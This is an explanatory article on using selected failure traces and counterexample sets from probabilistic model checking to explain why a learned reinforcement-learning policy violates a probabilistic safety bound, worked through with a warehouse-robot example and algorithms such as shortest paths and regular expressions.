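# Using selected failure traces to explain probabilistic safety violations of learned agents

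## Learned policies, failure probabilities and a worked example

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a rule for choosing its next action, called a policy, by acting and collecting rewards and penalties. In most modern systems a neural network computes the policy, and an engineer can't tell from the network's thousands of numbers why it chooses an action. Where a wrong action can do damage, the engineer needs a separate statement of what the agent may do. Because the world is noisy, this statement often limits a probability, for example by requiring that the chance of a crash be at most 5%.

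One way to explain why a trained policy breaks such a requirement is to show a person selected runs in which the agent fails. The idea comes from model checking, a family of methods for checking whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formally stated property. When the property does not hold, a model checker can usually produce a counterexample, such as a run that ends in a bad state. In *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues call counterexamples the most effective feature for convincing engineers that formal verification is valuable.

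Probabilistic model checking extends these methods to systems that involve chance. A single failing run is seldom enough to prove that the agent fails too often, so a counterexample is usually a set of failing runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. There may be many such sets.

### A robot, an aisle and a junction

As an example, a warehouse robot starts by entering either an aisle with a faulty sensor or a junction, each with probability 0.5. In the aisle, it crashes with probability 0.08 whatever it does and otherwise gets through safely. At the junction, it can cross at once or wait. Crossing at once ends in a crash with probability 0.01. Each step of waiting ends in a crash with probability 0.02 and in safety with probability 0.08; with the remaining probability of 0.90, the robot stays at the junction and has the same choice again. The learned policy always waits.

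The standard way to write this down is a Markov decision process, which for the robot fits in a small table. It has a finite set of states (the situations the robot can be in), including a start state, and a finite set of actions. The transition function T(s,a,s′) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the robot takes action a in state s.

| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
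|---|---|---|
| Start | Set off | Aisle 0.5, junction 0.5 |
| Aisle | Any | Crash 0.08, safe 0.92 |
| Junction | Wait | Crash 0.02, junction 0.90, safe 0.08 |
| Junction | Cross | Crash 0.01, safe 0.99 |
| Crash or safe | None | The run stays there |

Such a model contains two kinds of uncertainty, chance and choice. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Most of the time, the roll of a die determines which fruit they pick or whether the raven moves. Players have a choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them decide which fruit to take. Even this game has around 22,500 states in its full version, too many to write out in a table by hand.

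"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the robot, this means that the tenth step of waiting is exactly as dangerous as the first. If the danger in the real warehouse grew as the robot waited, the state would have to include the waiting time, and "junction" would split into many states.

### Fixing the policy

A Markov decision process has a definite failure probability only once a policy is fixed, because the chance of failure depends on which actions the agent chooses. The policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s). A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state, while a stochastic policy may divide the probability among several. Both are memoryless, since the action probabilities depend only on the current state.

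Once π is fixed, the choices disappear and only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain, a process in which every state has a single probability distribution over next states, and since the policy gives rise to it, it goes by the name of the induced Markov chain. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, gives the general rule:

P(s,s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · T(s,a,s′)

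The chance of moving from s to s′ is the sum, over all available actions, of the chance that the policy picks the action times the chance that the action leads to s′. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, calculate one such probability on a toy grid. The policy picks "up" at position A with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to position B with probability 0.2. No other action that the policy picks at A leads to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06.

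The robot's policy has π(wait|junction) = 1, so the sum reduces to the "wait" row of the table, which becomes the junction's row in the chain. If the robot instead chose between waiting and crossing with equal probability, the junction's row would be the average of the two rows. The robot would then crash with probability 0.5 · 0.02 + 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.015, stay at the junction with probability 0.45, and reach safety with probability 0.535.

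It matters a good deal what exactly counts as the policy. Many networks output a probability for each action, and an engineer can deploy such a network in two ways, by always taking the likeliest action or by drawing an action at random according to the probabilities. Gross and Spieker computed the chance of a collision both ways for a policy that they had trained on a simplified version of the video game *Crazy Climber*, in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. With the likeliest action every time, the probability was 0.0. With sampled actions it was 1.0. The network was the same and the induced chains were different, so a safety figure for "the network" would have meant nothing. (The gap is not always there. In a second game, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles, both versions collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84.)

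Model checking also has an older practice of requiring a guarantee under every possible policy. As Ábrahám and colleagues define it, a decision process meets an upper bound only if the bound holds for all policies. This requirement is appropriate when an adversary or somebody else's scheduler makes the choices, but it doesn't assess the particular policy a learned agent follows. In the obstacle game, the worst possible policy collides with probability 1.0, but an engineer learns little from this about the policy that scored 0.84.

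### Adding up the ways to crash

The failure region is the set of states that count as unsafe, which for the robot is the single state "crash". A failure trace is a finite run from the start to its first entry into the failure region. In a Markov chain the probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

Pr(s₀s₁…sₙ) = P(s₀,s₁) · P(s₁,s₂) · … · P(sₙ₋₁,sₙ)

Strictly, this is the chance that a run begins in this way, whatever it does afterwards.

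The robot can crash through the aisle in only one way, with probability 0.5 · 0.08 = 0.04. Through the junction it can crash in infinitely many. It may crash on the first step of waiting, with probability 0.5 · 0.02 = 0.01. It may survive one step and crash on the second, with 0.5 · 0.90 · 0.02 = 0.009, then 0.0081 for the third, and so on, each trace having nine tenths of the probability of the one before. The sum of this series is 0.01 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.10. Together with the aisle, the failure probability is

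0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14.

The definition of a failure trace includes the words "first entry" so that the sum counts each crash only once. A run that has crashed stays crashed, so without those words the list would also contain the same crash followed by one more step, then two more, and so on. Because each trace stops at the first entry, no failure trace is the beginning of another, and their probabilities can be added.

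Summing a series works for a single loop. In a chain with thousands of states and loops inside loops it is hopeless, and model checkers solve equations instead. Let pₛ be the probability of ever reaching the failure region from state s. Ábrahám and colleagues give three rules. If s is in the failure region, pₛ = 1. If the failure region is out of reach from s, pₛ = 0. In every other state pₛ is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

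pₛ = Σ P(s,s′) · pₛ′, summed over all next states s′.

At the junction this gives p = 0.02 · 1 + 0.90 · p + 0.08 · 0, so 0.10 · p = 0.02 and p = 0.2. From the start, the probability is again 0.5 · 0.08 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.14. The method needs the second rule because the "safe" state leads only to itself, so its averaging equation would otherwise be p = p, which any number satisfies.

At each step, a robot waiting at the junction crashes with probability 0.02, reaches safety with probability 0.08, and otherwise keeps waiting. The value 0.2 therefore means that one in five of the robots that wait there will crash. The risk is only 2% per step, but it adds up to 20% because the robot takes ten such steps on average.

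Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker, does this kind of calculation on large models. In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) describe three possible outcomes, somewhat simplified: the property holds, the property fails, or the computer runs out of time or memory. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, explains how Storm's result differs from a crash rate in a simulator. Simulation estimates the probability from a sample of runs, whereas Storm computes it numerically on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error. The calculation is only as good as the model. If the sensor in the real aisle fails more often than the table allows, 0.14 is accurate for the model but not for the real warehouse.

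### What a bound of 5% requires

Engineers write requirements of this kind in probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL for short. The robot's requirement is

P≤0.05(◊crash).

The diamond means "eventually", so ◊crash is true of a run that reaches the crash state at some point. The P with a bound attached is an operator of the logic, not the transition function P(s,s′) above. The formula holds if the total probability of the runs that satisfy the part in brackets is at most the bound, 0.05. The robot's failure probability is 0.14, so its policy violates the requirement.

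Adding a time limit to the formula, as in P≤0.05(◊≤11 crash), restricts it to crashes within the first eleven steps. The robot's probability of crashing in that time is about 0.105, compared with 0.14 when there is no limit. A robot that never moved would satisfy a bound on crashes alone, so Gross pairs the collision bound P≤0.01(◊collision) with a second formula, P≥0.99(¬collision U goal). Here U means "until", and the formula requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot avoids collisions until it reaches its goal.

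Training does not guarantee that the agent meets the safety bound, so the bound has to be checked afterwards. A reward function can penalize each collision but, as Gross points out, it only trades collisions off against progress, and the agent may learn to accept collisions if the reward for progress is large enough.

Suppose an engineer has a recording of one crash. If the requirement were "never crash", the recording would prove that the policy violates it, since one possible failing run is enough. If the requirement is "crash with probability at most 5%", the same recording proves almost nothing, because a policy that satisfies this requirement can still crash occasionally, and its crashes may look exactly like those of a policy that violates it.

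In the robot's case the two can be identical. The run that goes from the start into the aisle and crashes has probability 0.04 whether the policy is to wait at the junction or to cross it, because the robot never reaches the junction in this run. An engineer therefore cannot tell from this run which of the two policies is installed.

A single failure trace could refute the bound only if its own probability exceeded 0.05. The robot's most probable failure trace, the aisle trace, has a probability of 0.04, so none of its traces refutes the bound alone. In *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Han, Katoen and Damman observe that an upper bound fails exactly when the summed probability of all the failure traces exceeds it, and that the most probable trace often falls far short of the bound by itself. A set of failure traces whose total probability exceeds the bound is called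 a counterexample set, and it refutes the requirement.

### Waiting or crossing

Had the robot crossed at once, its chance of a crash at the junction would have been 0.01 instead of 0.2. The failure probability from the start would then be

0.5 · 0.08 + 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.045,

which is under the bound. One changed choice in one state is enough to turn a violation into compliance. Repairing the sensor is not: even a perfect sensor in the aisle would leave the 0.10 from the junction, twice what the requirement allows. Half measures at the junction fail too, if only just. The coin-tossing robot crashes there with probability 0.015 / 0.55, or about 0.027, and its total of roughly 0.054 is still too high.

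No policy can have a failure probability below 0.045. Gross notes that, for requirements of this type, some memoryless deterministic policy always attains the lowest possible probability and another attains the highest, so comparing "always cross" with "always wait" is enough. The comparison also shows that the robot has learned the worst available policy.

Knowing the best possible value is useful beyond toy examples. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a neural policy to order platelets for a blood bank, where units expire within days and running out endangers patients. The requirement was P≤0.05(◊≤200 empty), a chance of at most 5% that the stock runs out within 200 steps. The trained policy met this requirement with a probability of 0.029, but the best possible policy for the same model had a probability of about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰. Practically all of the remaining risk therefore came from the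 policy's choices rather than from unlucky demand, which the verdict "satisfied" alone would not show.

A gap between the actual and the best value shows that better choices exist but not where they are. In the robot example, only one state has a choice that matters, and anybody can find it by reading the table. The platelet policy picks among 31 order sizes, and its induced chain has 5,209 states. An engineer cannot read the table for a policy like that and will want to see some runs.

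The robot's most probable crash is the one in the aisle, which is four times as probable as any single crash at the junction. An engineer who saw only that run would order a new sensor. But the junction accounts for most of the crash probability, 0.10 out of 0.14, spread over infinitely many traces that differ only in how long the robot waited. Which failing runs should the engineer see, and could she tell from them that the waiting is the fault?

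## Finding the smallest set of failure traces that proves a violation

One way to answer the engineer's question is to show her the shortest list of failing runs that proves the violation. Han and colleagues defined "shortest" for Markov chains and reduced the search to finding the shortest paths through a network, as in route planning. For the robot, the list has three runs, which prove that the policy breaks the 5% bound. But about two thirds of their probability comes from the aisle, where waiting plays no part.

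### What counts as a proof

The model-checking literature calls a failure trace an "evidence" and a counterexample set simply a "counterexample". For a chain that violates a requirement P≤p(◊failure), Han and colleagues add three definitions:

- A strongest evidence is an evidence that is at least as probable as every other.
- A minimal counterexample is a counterexample with the fewest evidences.
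- A smallest counterexample is a minimal counterexample whose mass is at least as great as that of every other minimal counterexample.

In Han and colleagues' example, the bound is 0.5, and five of the failure traces have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. Together, these five form a counterexample with mass 0.76, but three are enough. The traces with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.12 form a minimal counterexample with mass 0.52. Replacing the 0.12 trace with the 0.15 trace raises the mass to 0.55 and gives the smallest counterexample. Han and colleagues prefer the greater mass because it exceeds the bound more clearly.

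A minimal set has the fewest traces of any set that proves the violation. This is stricter than requiring every trace in the set to be necessary. For example, the robot's seven most probable crashes at the junction, which happen on the first through seventh steps of waiting, have a combined probability of 0.0522, so they prove the violation without any traces from the aisle. Removing any one of them would bring the total below 0.05, but the set isn't minimal because a different set proves the violation with three traces.

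### Why a trace must stop at the first crash

The first-entry rule prevents double-counting of the same crash. Without it, a set could include both the aisle crash and the same run with one more step in the crash state, each with probability 0.04. Their sum of 0.08 would wrongly indicate a violation even for the robot that always crosses, whose true failure probability of 0.045 is within the limit.

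In *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, Hartmanns and Modderman (2026) used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the sum over all first-entry traces converges even when there are infinitely many of them.

Ábrahám and colleagues instead allow a set to contain both a trace and a longer version of it, but leave the longer one out of the sum. In one of their examples, a set contains a trace with probability 0.6 and the same trace with an extra step at the end. The set has mass 0.6, because adding both probabilities would give 1.2, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1.

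### Turning probabilities into distances

The algorithm of Han and colleagues first changes the chain so that all failures end in one new state, the target. It replaces all transitions out of each failure state with a single probability-1 transition to the target. A path to the target can now pass through the failure region only once, so the first-entry rule holds automatically. The change does not affect the failure probability.

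The algorithm then gives each transition a length:

w(s,s′) = −log P(s,s′)

The probability of a trace is a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The length of a whole path is therefore −log of its probability. The minus sign makes improbable transitions long and probable ones short, so the most probable failure trace is the shortest path from the start to the target. With natural logarithms, the transitions that matter for the robot have these lengths:

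| Transition | Probability | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Start to aisle | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Start to junction | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Aisle to crash | 0.08 | 2.526 |
| Junction to junction | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Junction to crash | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| Crash to target | 1 | 0 |

The path through the aisle has length 0.693 + 2.526 = 3.219, so its probability is e^(−3.219) = 0.04. The most direct path through the junction has length 4.605, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01. Each extra step of waiting adds 0.105 to the length, which multiplies the probability by 0.9.

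Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, finds the first trace. It records the shortest distance found so far from the start to each state. At each step it picks the nearest state whose distance is not yet final, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through the state gives a shorter path to any of its successors. The distance can be final because no transition has a negative length, so a path through a more distant state cannot be shorter. For a chain with n states and m transitions, the running time is on the order of m + n log n.

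For the robot this gives the aisle trace, with a mass of 0.04. That is not enough, so the algorithm keeps adding the next shortest path until the total exceeds the bound. This is the k shortest paths problem, but with k unknown in advance, so Han and colleagues need a method that can stop after any path and resume if necessary. Eppstein's algorithm has the best theoretical running time of those they considered, but they report that the recursive enumeration algorithm of Jiménez and Marzal does better in practice.

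Recursive enumeration works backwards from the destination. The last step into the robot's crash state comes from either the aisle or the junction. So the algorithm keeps one candidate for each, made of the best unused path to that state plus the final step:

1. The candidates are the aisle crash, with probability 0.04, and the crash on the first step of waiting, with 0.01. The algorithm takes the aisle crash. There is no other way into the aisle, so that side offers no further candidate.
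2. The algorithm takes the crash on the first step of waiting. The total is now exactly 0.05, which the requirement still allows.
3. The next best path to the junction contains one completed step of waiting and has probability 0.5 · 0.90 = 0.45. With the final step it gives a crash of probability 0.45 · 0.02 = 0.009. The total rises to 0.059 and the search ends.

The robot's smallest counterexample thus has three traces, with probabilities 0.04, 0.01 and 0.009. (The robot is an invented example. These figures and the others about it come from arithmetic on its table, not from an experiment.)

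The third trace visits the junction twice. Paths that repeat a junction have to count here, unlike in route planning, because a failing run may go round a loop many times before it fails.

The smallest set may not be unique. Ábrahám and colleagues give the example of a chain with nine states and a bound of 0.4 on the probability of failure. Its four most probable failure traces have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The first two add up to 0.375, which is below the bound, and adding either of the others brings the total to 0.4375. There are therefore two smallest counterexamples, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

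Eppstein's algorithm and recursive enumeration both need the whole graph in memory. Ábrahám and colleagues describe an alternative, Aljazzar and Leue's K*, which generates parts of the graph only when the search reaches them. K* can also use an estimate of the remaining distance to search promising directions first, provided the estimate never exceeds the true distance.

### Why no other set does better

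A greedy method that takes the most probable traces one after another gives the smallest counterexample. The proof is short, but the result isn't obvious, because greedy methods often fail on problems that look similar.

We rank all failure traces from most to least probable and let k be the smallest number for which the top k traces have a total probability above the bound. Let C be any other set of k failure traces. C must lack some trace σ from the top k and contain some trace σ′ from lower in the ranking. Replacing σ′ with σ leaves k traces in the set and does not lower its total probability, because σ is at least as probable as σ′. At most k such replacements turn C into the top k, so the original C cannot have a higher total probability than the top k.

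The same argument works for any number of traces. The top k − 1 traces have the most mass of any set of k − 1 traces, and by the choice of k, that mass does not exceed the bound. Every counterexample therefore has at least k traces, and none with exactly k has more mass than the top k.

Even an infinite collection of traces can be ranked from most to least probable. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, at most 100 traces can have a probability of 0.01 or more, at most 1,000 can have a probability of 0.001 or more, and so on.

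The proof uses only the probabilities of the traces, so what the agent does in a trace, and whether it could have acted differently, doesn't affect which traces the algorithm selects.

### When a finite list is enough

The robot can crash in infinitely many ways, but three traces were enough to prove the violation. Han and colleagues show that a finite set of traces is always enough when a requirement of the form P≤p is violated. In that case, the total failure probability L is greater than p. Adding the probabilities of the traces one by one brings the sum arbitrarily close to L, so the sum exceeds p after finitely many traces.

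A strict bound, P<p, can break this argument. It forbids a failure probability of exactly p, and a chain can violate it by having L = p. Suppose the robot's requirement were P<0.14(◊crash). The total is 0.14, so the robot violates it. But a list that stops after n crashes at the junction leaves out all the later ones, which have a combined probability of 0.10 · 0.9ⁿ. However long the list is, its mass stays below 0.14, and only the infinite set proves the violation. (Regular expressions, which can describe all turns of a loop in one formula, get round this.)

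The difficulty arises only if L equals p exactly. With the strict bound P<0.05, the robot's proof is shorter than before, because the aisle crash and the first crash at the junction have a combined probability of exactly 0.05, which violates the bound.

### Step limits and other requirements

Dijkstra's algorithm can give the wrong answer when the requirement has a time limit. Suppose a chain has a one-step route to failure with probability 0.1 and a three-step route with probability 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.729. The algorithm returns the three-step route because it is more probable, even if the requirement only covers failures within two steps.

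For such requirements, Han and colleagues use the Bellman-Ford algorithm. The best path to a state within h steps is the best path to one of its predecessors within h − 1 steps, plus the final transition, so the algorithm finds the best paths of at most one step, then of at most two, and so on up to the limit. This takes time proportional to h · m. If the limit is n − 1 or more, Dijkstra's algorithm still works, since a shortest path without loops never has more than n − 1 steps.

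To find the second and later paths under a step limit, Han and colleagues had to adapt recursive enumeration, because they knew of no existing algorithm for this problem. Their version keeps a separate ranking for each state and each number of steps. When it needs the next path, it goes back along the previous one, which has at most h steps, and looks for the next best alternative at each state. The total running time is of the order of

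h·m + h·k·log(m/n).

The h·m term is the time needed to find the first path. The remaining time grows with k, the number of traces in the answer. Since k can be exponential in the number of states, the search is fast only when the answer contains few traces.

With a limit of three steps, the three traces in the robot's smallest counterexample are the only ones that end in a crash, so they account for the entire failure probability of 0.059. With no limit, the same three traces account for well under half of the total failure probability.

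A limit on the number of steps is easy to handle because every transition adds one to the count. If the limit were on battery charge instead, and transitions used different amounts, finding the most probable crash within the limit would be NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases quickly.

The method also covers requirements that set a minimum probability for a good outcome, such as reaching the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99. Han and colleagues restate these as limits on the probability of failure. In this example, the requirement is violated if the runs that never reach the goal safely have a total probability above 0.01, so the algorithm lists those runs. They include runs that collide and runs that enter a part of the chain with no exit and no goal in it, such as when a robot parks forever.

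### Choices must be settled first

All of this assumes a Markov chain. In a decision process, where the agent's choices are not yet fixed, the most probable failing runs may include runs that no single policy can produce together. Ábrahám and colleagues give an example with a bound of 0.75, in which the two most probable failing runs have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. These add up to 0.9, which exceeds the bound, but the two runs begin with different actions in the same starting state, so an agent that produces one with its full probability cannot produce the other.

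For this reason, Ábrahám and colleagues define a counterexample for a decision process as a pair consisting of a scheduler (their usual word for a policy) and a counterexample for the Markov chain that the scheduler induces. The simplest way to find one is to compute the scheduler with the highest failure probability using the model checker, then search its chain for traces. Aljazzar and Leue instead build the scheduler during the search, by sorting the runs according to the choices they require. In the example with the bound of 0.75, their method finds three compatible runs with probabilities 0.5, 0.16 and 0.1, which sum to 0.76.

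A learned agent's trained policy already picks an action in every state, so it serves as the scheduler. Gross describes how the tool COOL-MC uses the policy to build an ordinary Markov chain. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the policy for an action in each state it reaches and adds only the next states that action can lead to. The chain can then be searched for traces.

If the policy is stochastic, traces in the induced chain don't show which action the robot took. The coin-tossing robot can crash on its first step at the junction either because it waited or because it crossed. Both crashes visit the same states, so in the induced chain they are one trace with probability 0.0075. Waiting contributes 0.005 of this and crossing 0.0025. To tell them apart, an engineer has to make the last action part of the state.

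### Proving a violation and removing it

The aisle crash accounts for 0.04 of the 0.059 probability in the robot's smallest counterexample, or 68%, but only 0.04 of the robot's total failure probability of 0.14, or 29%. An engineer who treated the counterexample as a representative sample of the crashes would wrongly conclude that most of them are aisle crashes.

Preventing these three crashes would not solve the problem. Even if she could prevent exactly these runs and leave every other run unchanged, the failure probability would be 0.14 − 0.059 = 0.081, still well above 0.05. To comply, she would have to remove at least 0.09, which means preventing the eight most probable traces (the aisle crash and seven crashes at the junction). Their total probability is 0.0922, which leaves a failure probability of 0.0478.

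A set of failure traces proves the violation if its total probability exceeds the bound p, and removing the set ends the violation if that probability is at least L − p, where L is the total failure probability. If L is at most 2p, removing any counterexample set therefore ends the violation. The robot's failure probability of 0.14 is nearly three times its bound, so this guarantee does not apply. It also does not apply to the nine-state chain of Ábrahám and colleagues, where L is 11/12 and the bound is 0.4. Removing the three traces of a smallest counterexample there would leave a failure probability of 0.479, which is still above the bound.

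For a policy that only just fails, ending the violation takes fewer traces than proving it. The coin-tossing robot has a failure probability of about 0.0536. Proving the violation takes three traces, with a combined mass of 0.0509. Removing any mass above 0.0036 would end the violation, and the single crash on the first step at the junction has twice that much.

The number of traces to remove is a poor measure of how hard a repair is, because an engineer cannot remove traces individually. She changes the sensor or the policy, and each change affects many traces at once. If she can only change the policy, she cannot prevent the aisle crash, and she would have to eliminate the 22 most probable crashes at the junction to reduce the total crash probability to 0.05. But making the robot cross instead of wait eliminates all the crashes that follow a step of waiting and replaces them with a single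 crash of probability 0.005.

Some methods look for the cause of a violation inside the counterexample set, so their results depend on how probability is distributed within that set. Ábrahám and colleagues describe one by Debbi and Bourahla, which tests whether changing a feature of a state would remove enough traces to bring the set's remaining mass to the bound or below it. It ranks the features that pass by the total mass of the traces through their state. A similar test on the robot's set could compare the aisle with the junction. The set has a mass of 0.019 without the aisle trace and 0.04 without the junction traces, so both pass, and the aisle ranks first. In the full chain, however, the crash probability is 0.10 after preventing every crash in the aisle and 0.04 after preventing every crash at the junction, so only the junction repair would meet the bound on its own.

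The set is still a sensible place to look for a bad choice. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses it this way for agents that cannot observe the full state of their surroundings. A learning algorithm proposes a policy. If the policy is too dangerous, the algorithm searches the runs in a counterexample set for a step where the policy's action differs from that of an oracle, a separate procedure that recommends actions. The algorithm may find no such step if the oracle's own recommendations do not meet the safety threshold.

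If the safe policy does meet the bound, it must disagree with the learned policy on at least one trace in the set. A run on which two policies make the same choices has the same probability under both. If every trace in the set were such a run, the safe policy's failure probability would also exceed the bound. In the robot example, the policy that always crosses meets the bound of 0.05 and has the same aisle crash with the same probability, 0.04. Any set with a mass above 0.05 must therefore contain at least one crash at the junction, where the two policies differ. But the argument guarantees only one such trace, which may be far down the list.

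How far down the ranking a failure appears depends partly on how much detail the model contains. Suppose the modeller had split the aisle's crash state into ten equally likely states, one for each shelf the robot could hit. The robot would behave as before and fail with the same probability of 0.14. But the aisle crash would now be ten traces with a probability of 0.004 each, and the seven most probable crashes at the junction would all rank above them. Those seven have a total probability of 0.0522, so they would be the new smallest counterexample, which would include no aisle crashes.

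## Grouping traces when the set is too large to read

The robot's smallest counterexample has only three traces because the bound of 0.05 is far below the robot's failure probability of 0.14. If the requirement allowed a crash probability of up to 0.13, the robot would still violate it, but the smallest counterexample would have 23 traces: the aisle crash and the first 22 crashes at the junction. The engineer would learn the same thing from each of those 22, that the robot waited and then crashed.

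| Bound | Traces in the smallest counterexample |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.13 | 23 |
| 0.139 | 45 |
| 0.1399 | 67 |

Beyond 0.13, each tenfold reduction in the gap between the bound and 0.14 adds another 22 traces.

### Why the sets get so large

Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, give a lower bound on the size of the set for a simple loop. Each turn of the loop ends in failure with probability ε and otherwise leads back to the beginning, so the system is certain to fail eventually. The n most probable failure traces have a total probability of 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. To prove that the failure probability exceeds 1 − δ, an engineer therefore needs at least

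log δ / log(1 − ε)

traces. With ε = 0.01, it takes about 690 traces to exceed 0.999 and about 920 to exceed 0.9999. (Han and colleagues report 689 traces for a loop of this kind. They print the bound as 0.9999, but by their own formula 689 belongs to 0.999, and 0.9999 would need 918.)

A single loop makes the list of traces long, but the list grows much faster when each pass through the loop can go many ways. Han and colleagues show this with a protocol in which N computers, connected in a ring, elect a leader. Each computer picks one of K identities at random, and the computer with the highest identity that nobody else has picked becomes the leader. If no identity is unique, all the computers pick again in another round. Electing a leader is the desired outcome, but the mathematics is the same as for a failure, so Han and colleagues treat it as the event whose probability is to be bounded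 and count the traces that lead to it.

Let W be the number of ways to pick the identities so that none is unique. There are Kᴺ ways to pick in total, so the number of traces that end with a leader in round R is

Wᴿ⁻¹ · (Kᴺ − W).

The first factor counts the possible histories of failed rounds, and the second counts the successful picks in the last round. (Han and colleagues call the growth double exponential. The count cannot exceed Kᴺᴿ, however, so it is exponential in N and in R, but not doubly so.)

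With four computers and two identities, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to pick. In two of them all four computers pick the same identity, and in six they split two and two, so W = 8. Round R contributes 8ᴿ traces, each with probability 1/16ᴿ, and the election succeeds in half of all rounds. The first six rounds contain 299,592 traces with a total probability of 0.984. To exceed 0.99, the set needs another 1,509,950 traces from the seventh round, which brings the total to 1,809,542. Reading them all at one per second, without a break, would take about three weeks. The selection from the seventh round is also arbitrary, because all 2,097,152 traces in that round are equally probable.

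More identities make ties rarer, but this does not always shorten the list. With four identities instead of two, the formula gives 129 traces to exceed 0.5, up from 9, because each round has more possible outcomes. It gives 250,684 traces to exceed 0.99, down from 1.8 million, because fewer rounds are needed.

In *Representing PCTL Counterexamples*, Damman also finds in case studies that the number of traces may grow exponentially. Chadha and Viswanathan doubt that anybody could understand a violation from such a set. Instead of traces, they propose using a small Markov decision process that violates the requirement by itself. A simulation relation matches its states to states of the original model, which proves that the original can behave in the same way. For the robot, three states are enough (the start, the junction and the crash), with transition probabilities 0.5, 0.90 and 0.02. This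 model crashes with probability 0.10.

Finding the smallest such model is NP-complete, and Chadha and Viswanathan show that even approximating its size is hard. However, they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a minimal one, meaning a model in which removing any state or transition would end the violation.

Some of their objections to traces do not apply to a trained policy. They want one form of counterexample for a large class of requirements, and they give a model in which proving the violation takes two incompatible choices in the same state, so no single Markov chain can contain both. In a trained policy, the choices are already fixed, and a finite set of traces is always enough to prove a violation of a bound of the form P≤p. Their remaining objection is that the list of traces is too long, but an engineer can shorten it and still use traces.

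### Writing a loop as a formula

Han and colleagues describe many traces at once with regular expressions, the notation that programmers use for searching text. Here the symbols are transitions instead of letters: (p,s) means "move to state s, with probability p". A star after an expression means that it may occur any number of times, including none. All the robot's crashes at the junction then fit on one line:

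(0.5, junction) (0.90, junction)* (0.02, crash)

Han and colleagues compute the total probability of such an expression with rules that they take from earlier work by Daws:

- A single transition (p,s) has the value p, and the empty expression has the value 1.
- If one expression follows another, their values are multiplied.
- If a bar separates two expressions, as in r | r′, a trace may match either, and their values are added.
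- A starred expression r* has the value 1/(1 − v), where v is the value of r. If v = 1, Han and colleagues set the value to 1.

The star rule is the sum of the series 1 + v + v² + …, with one term for each possible number of turns. For the junction it gives

0.5 × 1/(1 − 0.9) × 0.02 = 0.10,

the same result as before, without a list of traces. The aisle crash is (0.5, aisle)(0.08, crash), with a value of 0.04. Joining the two expressions with a bar gives a description of every crash the robot can have, with a value of 0.14. This one description also proves that the robot violates the strict bound P<0.14.

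Han and colleagues find the expressions automatically by removing states from the chain one at a time. Each removal replaces the routes through a state with direct transitions, each labelled with an expression for the steps it replaces. For example, removing the junction leaves a transition from the start to the crash with the label (0.5, junction)(0.90, junction)*(0.02, crash). The algorithm looks for the most probable failure trace and removes the states along it. Whenever this produces a direct transition from the start to the failure, the algorithm adds the value of that transition's expression to the total. It stops once the total exceeds the bound.

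For the robot, the algorithm first produces the aisle expression, with a value of 0.04, and then the junction expression, with 0.10. The engineer can drop the aisle expression, because the junction expression alone exceeds the bound of 0.05. This contradicts Han and colleagues' claim that the result is always minimal, meaning that dropping any one expression would leave too little probability. The algorithm stops as soon as the total exceeds the bound, which guarantees only that the last expression was necessary. The same problem occurs in one of their own examples, where the bound is 0.7 and the algorithm returns two expressions with values of 0.18 and 0.82.

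In the same example, removing the states in a different order gives a single expression with a value of 1. The order also affects readability. Even approximating the length of the shortest expression is intractable, so there is no efficient way to find the best order, and Han and colleagues rely on heuristics.

The star rule also gives the wrong value when there is a time limit. If only crashes within three steps count, the junction contributes 0.5 · (1 + 0.9) · 0.02 = 0.019, but the star rule would still give 0.10. The calculation then has to treat every possible length separately, which Han and colleagues say takes a great deal of computation.

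In the leader-election example, a single regular expression covers all rounds. It has Kᴺ + 4 symbols for N computers and K identities, so four computers with two identities need 20 symbols instead of 1.8 million traces. But the expression lists every possible pick, so it soon becomes unreadable as computers are added. Han and colleagues therefore first merge states that behave identically (bisimulation minimisation). This leaves one state for all failed picks and another for all successful ones, and the expression has six symbols however many computers there are. It means "start, fail and start again any number of times, then succeed".

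Another test of the method used Crowds, a protocol for anonymous web browsing. A user's message travels through randomly chosen members of a group, so a member who receives it can't tell who sent it. In the model, a sender is identified once a dishonest member has observed them twice. With two honest members and one dishonest one, merging reduces the model from 77 states to 34. The resulting expression describes two observations by the dishonest member, each preceded by any amount of harmless forwarding. Its value is 0.274, the full probability of identification, whereas the most probable single trace has a probability of 1/9.

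### Grouping traces by their route

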